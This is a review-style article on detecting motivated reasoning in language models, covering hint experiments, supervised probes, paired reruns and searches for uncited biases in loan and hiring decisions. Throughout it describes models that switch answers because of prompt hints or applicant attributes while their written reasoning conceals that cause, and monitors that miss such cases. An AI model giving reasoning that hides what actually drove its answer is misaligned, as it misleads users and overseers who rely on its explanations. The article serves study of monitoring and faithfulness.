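# Detecting biased or motivated reasoning in language models without supervised probes

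## What motivated reasoning in a language model is, and what a detector must find

Large language models usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This text can mislead people, who often treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. If someone adds a line to the prompt that favours one option, such as a user's opinion or a remark credited to an expert, the model may switch to that option and write an argument for it that doesn't mention the added line. Researchers call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology.

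Since the cause can be missing from the text, some researchers look for it inside the model. Their best-known tool is the supervised probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, using examples already labelled as motivated or not. Those labels take work to produce, and they cover only the kinds of added line that somebody thought to test. Other methods are designed to work without labels. How well they work depends a good deal on what they are meant to detect, because people use "motivated reasoning" to mean several different things.

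### How a model writes its reasoning

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step in one line:

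h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a is the output of the layer's attention part, and f is the output of its feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately, while attention adds information from selected earlier tokens to the current token's vector. The running sum at each token is the residual stream. All the intermediate vectors the model computes are its activations.

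*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that after the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A chain of thought takes a few hundred or a few thousand of these steps. The prompt remains in the context throughout, so the model can attend to a remark about an expert at any step, including the one that produces the final answer letter. Nothing in this process forces the written reasoning to describe the computation that produces it.

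### One question, asked twice

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Saturn. Given only the question, a model writes that Jupiter rotates in just under ten hours and correctly answers B. When the prompt also includes "An expert indicates the answer is D," the model writes that Saturn is the most flattened of the planets, that rotation causes flattening, and that Saturn must therefore spin fastest, and it answers D. The premises are true and the inference sounds reasonable, but the model's reasoning never mentions the expert.

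The added line is a hint, meaning any content in the prompt that favours one answer without being a reason for it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the test of asking a question with and without a hint. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024), which Turpin co-wrote, describes one of the original versions. The prompt opened with worked examples whose answer was always "(A)", and the models then reasoned in favour of (A) on a new question.

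The wording of the expert hint comes from Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, who also supply the definitions. They compare the hinted option with the model's answer without the hint and its answer with it. The planet question can fall out in three ways:

| Case | Answer without the hint | Hint | Answer with the hint | Would removing the hint change the answer? |
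|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | B | D | D | Yes |
| Resistant | B | D | B | No |
| Aligned | B | B | B | No |

A few responses fit none of these, because the model switches to an option that nobody suggested. Mirtaheri and Belkin found them uncommon.

The definitions don't depend on whether the model's answer is correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin attach the hint to every option in turn, including the correct one, so a model that switches from a wrong answer to the right one because of the hint still counts as motivated. Work on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, often does take correctness into account. For example, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false.

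The table also depends on the model giving the same answer each time to the same prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin ensure this by always taking the most probable next token. Models in ordinary use pick tokens partly at random, so one pair of answers is weak evidence that a hint had an effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept the questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. This measures reliance on a hint as a change in how often the model gives the hinted answer. If that answer comes up in 30% of runs without the hint and 60% of runs with it, roughly half of the hinted answers in the second group would have come up anyway, and we can't tell which ones from the counts.

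### What the word "motivated" does and does not claim

In psychology, the term implies a motive. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of the reasoning. She distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. On her account, people who favour a conclusion search their memory for beliefs that support it and try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they can't, they give up the conclusion. They don't notice how selective their search was, so they feel objective.

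The planet example resembles the second half of that story, the search for a presentable case, but the wish is missing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which contains an early use of the term for language models, describes a case with a possible wish. After reinforcement learning on user feedback, models wrote reasoning that justified whatever the training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the situation. The paired test does not require such a training history, because it only checks whether an answer changed.

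Attempts to find the human pattern in language models have had little success. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments, first run on people, on ten models. No model's average responses correlated strongly with the human ones. This result is only loosely relevant to hints, because the human studies worked partly by reminding participants of their party loyalties, and a model without an assigned persona has no obvious party loyalty.

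Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) present a more damaging challenge in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They gave four frontier models factual questions along with a false claim and varied who made the claim. Models followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than from the user. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. We would expect neither result if the models were trying to please the user. Both fit a model that treats a statement in its prompt as evidence and sometimes gives it too much weight. *BASIL* (2025) raises the same worry about sycophancy tests in general, since the added text may contain valid evidence and the changed answer may be a rational update.

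The expert hint does not clearly fit the definition of a hint, because a person unsure about the length of a day on Saturn would be sensible to give an expert's word some weight. In the experiments the expert's word is uninformative, since the researchers attribute every option to the expert in turn, but a single prompt does not show this to the model. Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s. Kunda recounts that critics argued prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without any motive. For language models, the cautious choice is to use "motivated" to mean only that the answer depended on the hint, without implying wishes or irrationality.

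Bias is the broadest of the related terms. Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds, including black squares printed beside the correct answers in worked examples, an irrelevant fact about one option, and the order in which two options appear. Sycophancy is bias caused by the user's views, though researchers often count expert hints as sycophancy too. A bias need not suggest an answer. Macar and colleagues, for example, gave a model the same résumé under names typical of different genders and ethnic groups and studied how its reasoning changed.

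Reasoning is unfaithful when its text leaves out or misstates what produced the answer. A model that writes "the expert says D, and I will defer to that" has given a motivated response with faithful reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that twelve open-weight reasoning models made such acknowledgments at rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every chain of thought that omits a hint as unfaithful. They argue that any short text must omit most of a large computation, so some of these chains of thought are merely incomplete. This is a reasonable objection to claims about the text, but it doesn't bear on whether the answer depended on the hint.

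### Three targets that are easy to confuse

Hint presence is the easiest thing to detect. It means that the text or the activations contain recoverable information about the hint, whether or not the hint affected anything. Attention can fetch the hint at any step, so traces of it should be widespread. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that a trained classifier could recover the hinted letter from activations at the end of the chain of thought, even in responses whose answer went against the hint. A model that reads "an expert indicates the answer is D" and still answers B may well have D encoded in its residual stream.

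Settling on an answer before reasoning is a different property, and it can occur without a hint. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often move to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that the remaining steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports early answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and links the effect to how easy the task is for the model. On easy questions, the model may simply recall the answer, as people often do. The settled answer can also be wrong. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes that its measure tracks the answer the model will eventually give, whether or not that answer is correct. Reading an answer from early activations with a classifier also doesn't show that the model has settled on it, because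 the model itself might still choose another at that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction from experiments on arithmetic.

The paired test measures hint reliance, meaning that the answer would change if the hint were removed. An earlier workshop paper, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, describes such an answer as "counterfactually dependent on the hint".

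The planet question shows that a hint can be present, and an answer settled early, without the hint affecting the answer. If the hint is changed to "An expert indicates the answer is B," the model answers B, as it did before. Its activations contain the hint, and it may have settled on B before writing a word, because it learned the relevant fact about Jupiter in training. If the hint is removed, the model still answers B. Detectors that respond to hint presence or to early answers will wrongly flag this response.

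A model can also rely on a hint without settling on an answer early. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought that had followed a hint without mentioning it, pasted longer and longer opening portions into a prompt with no hint, and let the model continue. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the portions got longer. The hint had influenced many small choices about what to recall and when to backtrack, which they call "nudged reasoning". This fits poorly with the common picture of a model that picks its answer and then makes up an excuse. Mirtaheri and Belkin describe motivated reasoning as rationalising a pre-determined answer, but their labels come only from the pair of answers, so they record whether the model relied on the hint but not when it settled on its answer.

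Even this definition of reliance can miss cases where the model took its answer from the hint. A model could copy B from the expert on a question it would have got right unaided. That response counts as aligned under the test because the model would have given the same answer without the hint. If a detector flags the response, that counts as an error under the labels, even though the detector may be right about how the model reached its answer.

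Once the model has answered, anyone who knows the hint can identify resistant cases without a detector, because the answer differs from the hint. The hard task is to tell motivated cases from aligned ones. Both end on the hinted letter and both have the hint in the prompt, so a detector that measures only whether the hint is present should do no better than guessing. Before the model starts reasoning, the detector must also separate motivated cases from resistant ones, and measuring which answer the model leans towards may help a lot with that. Good results before reasoning are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work after the answer. Rerunning the question without the hint would avoid the need for a detector, but it takes a second run and requires knowing which part of the prompt to delete.

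### Where labels come in

The meaning of "unsupervised" varies in this literature. Chua and colleagues call their training method unsupervised because it needs no correct answers, although they fine-tune the model on pairs of prompts and target responses. For detectors, the question is where the method uses labels for motivated reasoning.

Labels can be used to fit a detector. For example, training adjusts a supervised probe's parameters until its scores match the labels. An unsupervised detector might instead find the direction along which activations vary most, or measure how strongly the final token attends to the hint, neither of which requires fitting to labels.

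Labels can enter afterwards, when someone has to choose a layer, a sign and a threshold. A model with 32 layers has 32 candidates. A direction found without labels has no natural sign, so a high score could indicate either motivated or unmotivated reasoning. Classifying a case from its score also requires a threshold. A researcher who makes these choices by checking which option best separates labelled cases has used supervision, though less than a probe uses.

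Alternatively, researchers can use labels only at testing, to check whether the finished detector works. This use is harmless, and any honest evaluation requires it.

The usual test score is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a detector scores three motivated responses 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three aligned ones 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs. The 0.9 beats all three aligned scores. The 0.7 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.8, and the 0.4 does the same. The detector wins 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.78. (A tie would count as half a win.)

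Computing that figure requires no threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the same detector catches two of the three motivated responses and wrongly flags one aligned response. The figure does depend on the sign of the scores, and reversing them means the detector ranks only 2 of the 9 pairs correctly, or 0.22. If the detector were guessing, all 20 ways to split the six scores into three motivated and three aligned would be equally likely. Four of them give 7 or more correct pairs, so guessing reaches at least 0.78 one time in five. Choosing the better sign after seeing the labels raises that to two times in five.

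## The supervised probe used as the yardstick

To judge a detector that needs no labels, we have to compare it with one that uses them. The best candidate is the probe that Mirtaheri and Belkin published in March 2026. Its labels come from the paired test, so they show whether the model relied on the hint. Most other probes in this area learn to predict something related instead, such as the final answer or whether the text mentions the hint.

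### From paired runs to labels

Mirtaheri and Belkin used three small open models, with about four to eight billion parameters each: Qwen-3-8B with its thinking mode on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They took 4,000 questions each from MMLU, AQuA (algebra word problems) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), and 1,000 from ARC-Challenge (school science). They kept a fifth of each set for testing.

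Each model answered every question once without a hint, and then, for each of three kinds of hint, once per option with a hint favouring that option. The first kind is the expert's remark from the planet example. The "consistency" hint is a fake earlier turn in which the model answers (D), followed by the user asking it to explain its reasoning. The "metadata" hint is an XML tag that gives D as the correct choice. The consistency hint influenced the models most and the metadata hint least. AQuA produced the largest share of resistant cases, while CommonsenseQA produced many more motivated ones, perhaps because a model is easier to sway when it can't derive the answer.

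Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the answers to label each response as motivated, aligned or resistant. For expert and metadata hints, they then removed responses that mentioned the hint by dropping every chain of thought containing "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They checked a sample with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and found that this filter caught nearly all the mentions. They did not filter the consistency responses, so some of those may refer to the earlier answer.

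### The Recursive Feature Machine

The simplest supervised probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly use a more flexible probe, the Recursive Feature Machine, introduced in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022).

The method builds on kernel machines, which score a new example by its similarity to the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine measures similarity in a fixed way, which is a disadvantage with activations because each vector has thousands of numbers and most of them may be unrelated to the hint. The Recursive Feature Machine instead learns which directions matter by repeating three steps.

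It starts by computing the similarity between activations x and x′:

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

The expression under the root is a squared distance in which the matrix M sets the weight of each direction. L controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. M usually starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.

Next comes a ridge regression, which finds a coefficient for every training example:

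α = y [K(X, X) + λI]⁻¹ and f(x) = α K(X, x)

y holds the labels, 1 for motivated and 0 otherwise, and K(X, X) holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples. The score f(x) is the sum of the similarities between x and each training example, multiplied by that example's coefficient. A larger λ keeps the model from fitting every individual label too closely.

The last step replaces M, using the gradients of the fitted score:

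M = (1/N) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) points in the direction in which the score changes fastest at training example i. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives a matrix that is large along that direction, and the new M is the average of these matrices over all N examples. Directions that changed the score gain weight, and the others fade. (A common variant, described in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), takes the square root of the matrix before using it again.)

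For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the label depends only on the first. The point (0, 0) then has the same label as (0, 3) and a different label from (1, 0). With ordinary distance and L = 1, its similarity to (0, 3) is e⁻³, about 0.05, and its similarity to (1, 0) is e⁻¹, about 0.37, so the point with the different label counts as more similar. If the fitted score rises by 2 per unit of the first number and doesn't change with the second, every gradient is (2, 0), and the new M has 4 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The similarity to (0, 3) then rises to 1, and the similarity to (1, 0) falls to about 0.14.

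Mirtaheri and Belkin run the loop ten times. They choose λ, L and one further setting from 18 combinations, by AUROC on validation questions.

According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the Recursive Feature Machine is especially useful when the label depends on a few directions in a way that no single weighted sum can capture. Telling motivated from aligned cases before the reasoning may be a task of this kind. Suppose the activations separately encode the hinted letter and the letter the model leans towards. If the letters match, the response will probably be aligned. A weighted sum can't detect a match across all the options, but a kernel can. This might explain why the Recursive Feature Machine beat linear probes most clearly before the reasoning. After the reasoning, it still did better on Qwen and Gemma, but linear probes did better on Llama.

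### Recovering the hint

Before looking for reliance on the hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict the hinted letter from the activation at the last token of the reasoning. On Qwen and Gemma, the probes were more than 86% accurate in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. On Llama they were less accurate but well above chance.

For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, they also tracked the hint through the reasoning. At layer 20, the probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest the model re-engages with the hinted choice as it approaches its answer.

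Where this U-shaped curve dips in the middle, the model can still have access to the hint, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt, while the probe reads the residual stream at only one token. The rise at the end is also ambiguous. Activations there should encode the answer the model is about to give, which in motivated and aligned responses is the hinted letter, so a probe could do well just by reading the answer. But this can't fully explain the high accuracy at the last token, because the probe also recovered the hint from responses whose answer went against it.

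If a probe can read the hint even when the model rejects it, recovering the hint doesn't show that the model relied on it. Suppose a recovery probe names the hinted letter in 95 of 100 motivated responses and 95 of 100 aligned ones. If we flag a response whenever the probe succeeds, we flag 95 of each, and the AUROC is 0.5. The probe's training labels are the letters that the researchers put in the prompt, which anyone with the prompt can look up. Recovery is useful mainly for checking how much information about the hint is available to a detector. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that poor access to the hint explains why their reliance probes also did less well on Llama.

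### Detecting reliance

For the reliance task, they trained new probes on the motivated, aligned and resistant labels and compared them with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, a language model that judged each response from its text. The monitor received the hinted prompt, the chain of thought, the final answer and a description of the hint, then scored from 0 to 1 whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

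| When the probe reads the activations | Motivated cases against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | Aligned and resistant cases | AUROC of 0.65–0.82 |
| Before the reasoning | Aligned cases | About level with the monitor |
| After the reasoning | Aligned cases | Well above the monitor for Qwen and Gemma, slightly above for Llama |

The AUROC range covers averages over hint types or benchmarks, so single settings may fall outside it. That row has no monitor comparison because there is no text to judge before the reasoning starts. In the middle row, the probe matched the monitor even though the probe had only the prompt and the monitor had the whole response, which is quite impressive. If the result holds up, a developer could stop a motivated response before spending compute on the reasoning.

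The comparison after the reasoning matters most for other detectors, since motivated and unmotivated responses both end on the hinted letter. In one ARC-Challenge example, Qwen switched from A to B because of a metadata tag and argued for B without mentioning the tag. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, classified the response as not motivated, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger monitor might narrow the gap.

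A more serious doubt is that the probes may be measuring question difficulty instead of hint influence. *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, an informal write-up, describes linear probes on OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a larger open reasoning model. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.849 before any reasoning. The author, who calls the write-up "extremely rushed", points out that the model may be easier to sway on hard questions and that difficulty may also be detectable in the activations. The author proposes training a probe on activations from prompts without hints to see whether it predicts influence equally well, but had not yet run this test.

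The same doubt applies to Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, even when they are applied after the reasoning. Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions, with one hint for each option. On half of the questions it resists every hint against its own answer, which produces 100 aligned responses and no motivated ones. On the other half it follows every hint, which produces 300 motivated responses and 100 aligned ones. A detector that only recognises the questions on which the model is easy to sway would have an AUROC of 0.75, because it would score each motivated response above half of the aligned responses and level with the rest. Yet it couldn't tell which answers on a given question depended on the hint. Comparing motivated and aligned responses to the same question would remove this advantage.

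### Probes for the answer and for the acknowledgment

Other probes have a different target, so their labels are easier to obtain. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning. The experiments covered five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four yes-or-no tasks, with no hints in the prompts. Each probe is the average activation before a "yes" answer minus the average before a "no". A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and that difference.

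At its best layer, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases on three of the tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging social behaviour and judging claims about sport. On logical deduction it reached only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the model probably works out many of those answers as it writes.

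Cox and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects the answer by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at every token the model generated. They report in their abstract that this flipped over 50% of answers. That figure means little on its own, because a model too damaged to reason would flip about half its answers by guessing on yes-or-no questions. They therefore also steered with random directions of equal size, at right angles to the probe's. These flipped many answers too, levelling off at around half, but the probe's direction flipped more in every case, especially in the larger models.

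Some of the steered responses look a lot like motivated reasoning. One model, told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, repeated the fact and then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. In other responses the model invented a false premise to support the new answer. Most often the reasoning was worse, with both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 responses and found this in 108.

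These experiments have three limitations. The steering continued through the tokens that state the answer, so Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of its effect may come from pushing directly on the answer letter. When they tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect beyond the random baseline. The prompts also contain no hints, so a successful probe shows that the model had an early answer but doesn't show that it relied on a hint.

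Other probes target acknowledgment. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) report that directions in the middle and late layers partly encode whether reasoning is faithful. Steering along these directions converted up to 46% of unfaithful responses to faithful ones, with side effects below 5%.

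A follow-up by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had more mixed results. Steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models tested. On MMLU with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, steering raised the share of its responses mentioning the hint from 62% to 89%, but the share giving the hinted answer hardly changed, going from 32% to 35%. A probe for whether a model acknowledges a hint therefore can't replace a probe for whether it relies on the hint. Across four kinds of hint on GPQA, the AUROC of the probes had no relation to how well steering worked.

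### What the probe costs

Producing the labels takes the most compute. For the expert hint on MMLU alone, Mirtaheri and Belkin's design requires 4,000 answers without a hint and 16,000 with one. Over all four benchmarks and three hints, the total is about 193,000 chains of thought per model, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Scoring a new response takes comparatively little compute, because the model has already computed the activations.

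A probe trained on too few examples can overfit. Nguyen and colleagues had roughly 300 training examples per setting, fewer than the dimensions of a single activation vector. Their probes separated the training examples perfectly in every setting, with an AUROC of 1.00, but scored only 0.61 to 0.70 for individual hints on new GPQA questions. These scores are optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same test questions to choose the best layer.

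The labels also have only a narrow use. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained separate probes for before and after the reasoning in each of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and hint type. Separate probes for the two positions seem necessary, because in the OLMo experiments a probe trained at the end of the prompt scored 0.749 there but 0.563 at the end of the reasoning. How far probes transfer from one kind of unfaithfulness to another is a separate question.

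The paired test is the most restrictive requirement. Researchers can label a response only if they know the hint, can delete it, and can tell whether two answers are the same. Comparing option letters is easy, but essays and advice are hard to compare because two runs will differ in wording even if the hint had no effect. Mirtaheri and Belkin name tasks beyond multiple choice and less explicit biases as open problems.

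Anyone who could train a probe for a given hint could therefore also run the paired test for that hint, so the probe mainly saves the second run. That saving is useful at scale, but the probe offers no obvious help with a bias that nobody has thought to look for. A method without labels could be useful for detecting such biases even if it scored well below the probe on multiple-choice questions.

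## Tests on answers and on the written reasoning

The most direct way to find out whether a hint affected an answer is to delete the hint and ask again. Since this test supplies the labels for Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe, a detector can use less compute than a rerun but can't be more accurate. The rerun also doesn't require access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It is harder to use when the model's answers vary from run to run, and even harder when nobody knows what to delete.

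### How many reruns it takes

A single pair of answers can mislead when the model picks tokens partly at random. Suppose a model picks D in 40% of runs, with or without the hint. It would pick something else in the first run and D in the second in about 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4). The paired test would call these pairs motivated, although the hint had no effect.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, ran into this problem with real models. They took maths questions that Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B had got wrong, asked them again with a user's remark favouring the correct answer, and kept the responses that switched to that answer without mentioning the remark. When asked the same questions once more without the remark, the models solved 59% of them. They failed only 25–29% of the questions on two fresh attempts in a row. This is to be expected,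 because the questions a model fails once include many that it usually gets right. Angdembay and colleagues therefore claim only that the answer changed when the remark was there, not that the model was unable to find it alone.

Repeating the runs helps, but it takes many of them. Even with the 100 runs per condition that Macar and colleagues used, chance can produce the ten-point rise they looked for. If the true share of hinted answers is 30% in both conditions, the difference between the two samples has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a rise of at least ten points appears roughly 6% of the time. That rate is tolerable for choosing a few dozen questions to study, but a search over thousands of questions would produce many false leads. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

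Some influences can't be deleted. A résumé needs a name, so the test has to swap one name for another and compare the decisions.

### Searching for influences that nobody has named

A rerun can only test for a bias that someone already suspects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the biases to test. The method looks for attributes that change a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its chain of thought. It needs a large set of similar cases with a yes-or-no decision, such as loan applications, and it uses only the tested model's replies.

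The method first converts each application to a vector with a text-embedding model and groups similar applications into ten clusters. OpenAI's o3 model then reads three applications from each cluster and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. It has no access to the tested model's decisions, so it can't pick out patterns that occurred in them by chance.

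For each attribute, o3 also writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, follows these instructions to produce two versions of each application that should differ only in that attribute. Another model checks the versions and rejects attributes whose edits also changed other things. This check rejected 42% of the candidates, which suggests that it is hard to change one attribute without changing anything else.

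The tested model then decides on both versions. Pairs with the same decision twice contain no evidence of an effect. For the others, McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b counts the applications that the model approves only with the attribute, and c counts those it approves only without it. Suppose that b is 60 and c is 30 out of 1,000 applications. The statistic is (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10, and a value at least this large would arise by chance about 0.16% of the time if the attribute made no difference. The effect size is (60 − 30)/1,000, or three percentage points. Testing more attributes makes a false positive more likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of attributes tested. This result would be significant if 30 attributes were tested, but not if 40 were.

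GPT-5-mini also reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs. If more than 30% of these responses cite the attribute as a factor in the decision, the method drops the attribute, because the written reasoning discloses its influence fairly openly. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it. Testing starts with 20 applications per cluster and doubles the number at each stage, stopping early for attributes that already have strong evidence or have little chance of reaching significance. This saves about a third of the compute.

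Arcuschin and colleagues ran the method on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Decision | Cases | Uncited preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to interview | 1,336 | Women (five models), Black-sounding names (five), Spanish speakers (one) |
| Whose loan to approve | 2,500 | Women (five), proficient English (three), formal writing (two), ethnic minorities (two), minority religions (one) |
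| Whom to admit to university | 1,500 | Racial minorities (four), women (three) |

The effects are small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from a minority religion than for those from the majority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, its reasoning treated the applicant's debt as decisive in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. This is very close to what people usually mean by motivated reasoning, and no researcher had to suggest religion in advance.

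To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt. The method found 85% of the biases the model was told to hide, always with the right direction, and correctly dropped all those the model stated openly. When they repeated the loan experiment with five random seeds, they found a gender bias every time. However, only 67% of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is surprisingly few for results that had to pass a much stricter threshold.

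The method also can't find an influence that o3 doesn't propose, and a model with no findings may still be biased. The method found no uncited biases in Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, largely because Grok comments so freely on applicants' demographics. For Grok, the method dropped 27 of 30 attributes that it flagged in the other six models, 13 of them because Grok mentioned them. In some of these mentions, Grok said the attribute was irrelevant, which the citation check tends to count as citing it.

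We can't compare these results with a probe's AUROC, because they describe a whole set of decisions. We also can't use them to determine whether religion mattered in a particular applicant's rejection. The two methods could work together, though, because once the search has found an attribute, the paired applications supply the kind of labels a supervised probe needs.

### Looking for an admission

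With only one response and no rerun, the obvious test is to check the reasoning for a statement that the model used the hint. How much this catches depends on how often models include such a statement when they use the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young collected 10,276 responses in which a hint had moved one of twelve open models to a wrong answer. According to Claude Sonnet 4, which judged the reasoning, 69.7% acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate depended heavily on the type of hint:

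| What the hint claimed | Responses acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The model itself had given this answer before | 35.5% |

A search for acknowledgments would therefore miss about three in ten of these cases overall, and nearly two in three when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. Searching only the final reply would miss far more. With a cruder keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final replies.

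Small changes in what counts as an admission can change these rates considerably. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three classifiers to the same responses and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. Some classifiers accept any mention of the hint, while others require the reasoning to depend on it. Rates can differ even more between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases in *Lie to Me* but in 39% in earlier work by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition and possible updates to the model.

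*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In tests run in December 2025, eleven models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of responses, with GPT-5.2 lowest at 2.0%. But this is a share of all responses to questions with hints, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. Models had no use of the hint to mention in those cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models use a hint without mentioning it.

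Mehta also tried telling the models to look for hints and report them. In the main experiment, every response then mentioned one. However, so did 68.2% of responses to questions without a hint. Both figures are questionable because the detector for admissions looked for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice". If the same detector scored the questions without hints, it would have counted a reply that there were no hints as reporting one. A separate comparison gives a better reason to avoid the instruction. With it, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of responses choosing the hinted wrong answer rose from 29.5% to 53.2%.

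Asking a model afterwards is no more reliable. When Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed a hint and whether it had influenced them, 99.4% of replies in the standard condition confirmed noticing it. But the question is leading, and a model can easily find the hint by rereading the conversation, so these replies show only that the prompt contained a hint, which we already knew.

### Traces of a hint that goes unmentioned

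A hint may change a model's written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava measured this by splitting a hint's effect on the answer into two parts. The indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, is how much the answer changes when we swap in reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint but keep the hint out of the prompt. The direct effect, which bypasses the reasoning, is how much the answer changes when we add the hint to the prompt but leave the reasoning unchanged.

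When the hint came from a professor, reasoning that contained no hint-related words still showed a clear indirect effect for Llama-3.3-70B on two sets of questions and for Qwen-3-32B on one. Qwen's reasoning always mentioned the hint on the other set, so the effect couldn't be measured there. The direct effect was usually larger when the answer was hidden in metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the correct options in worked examples.

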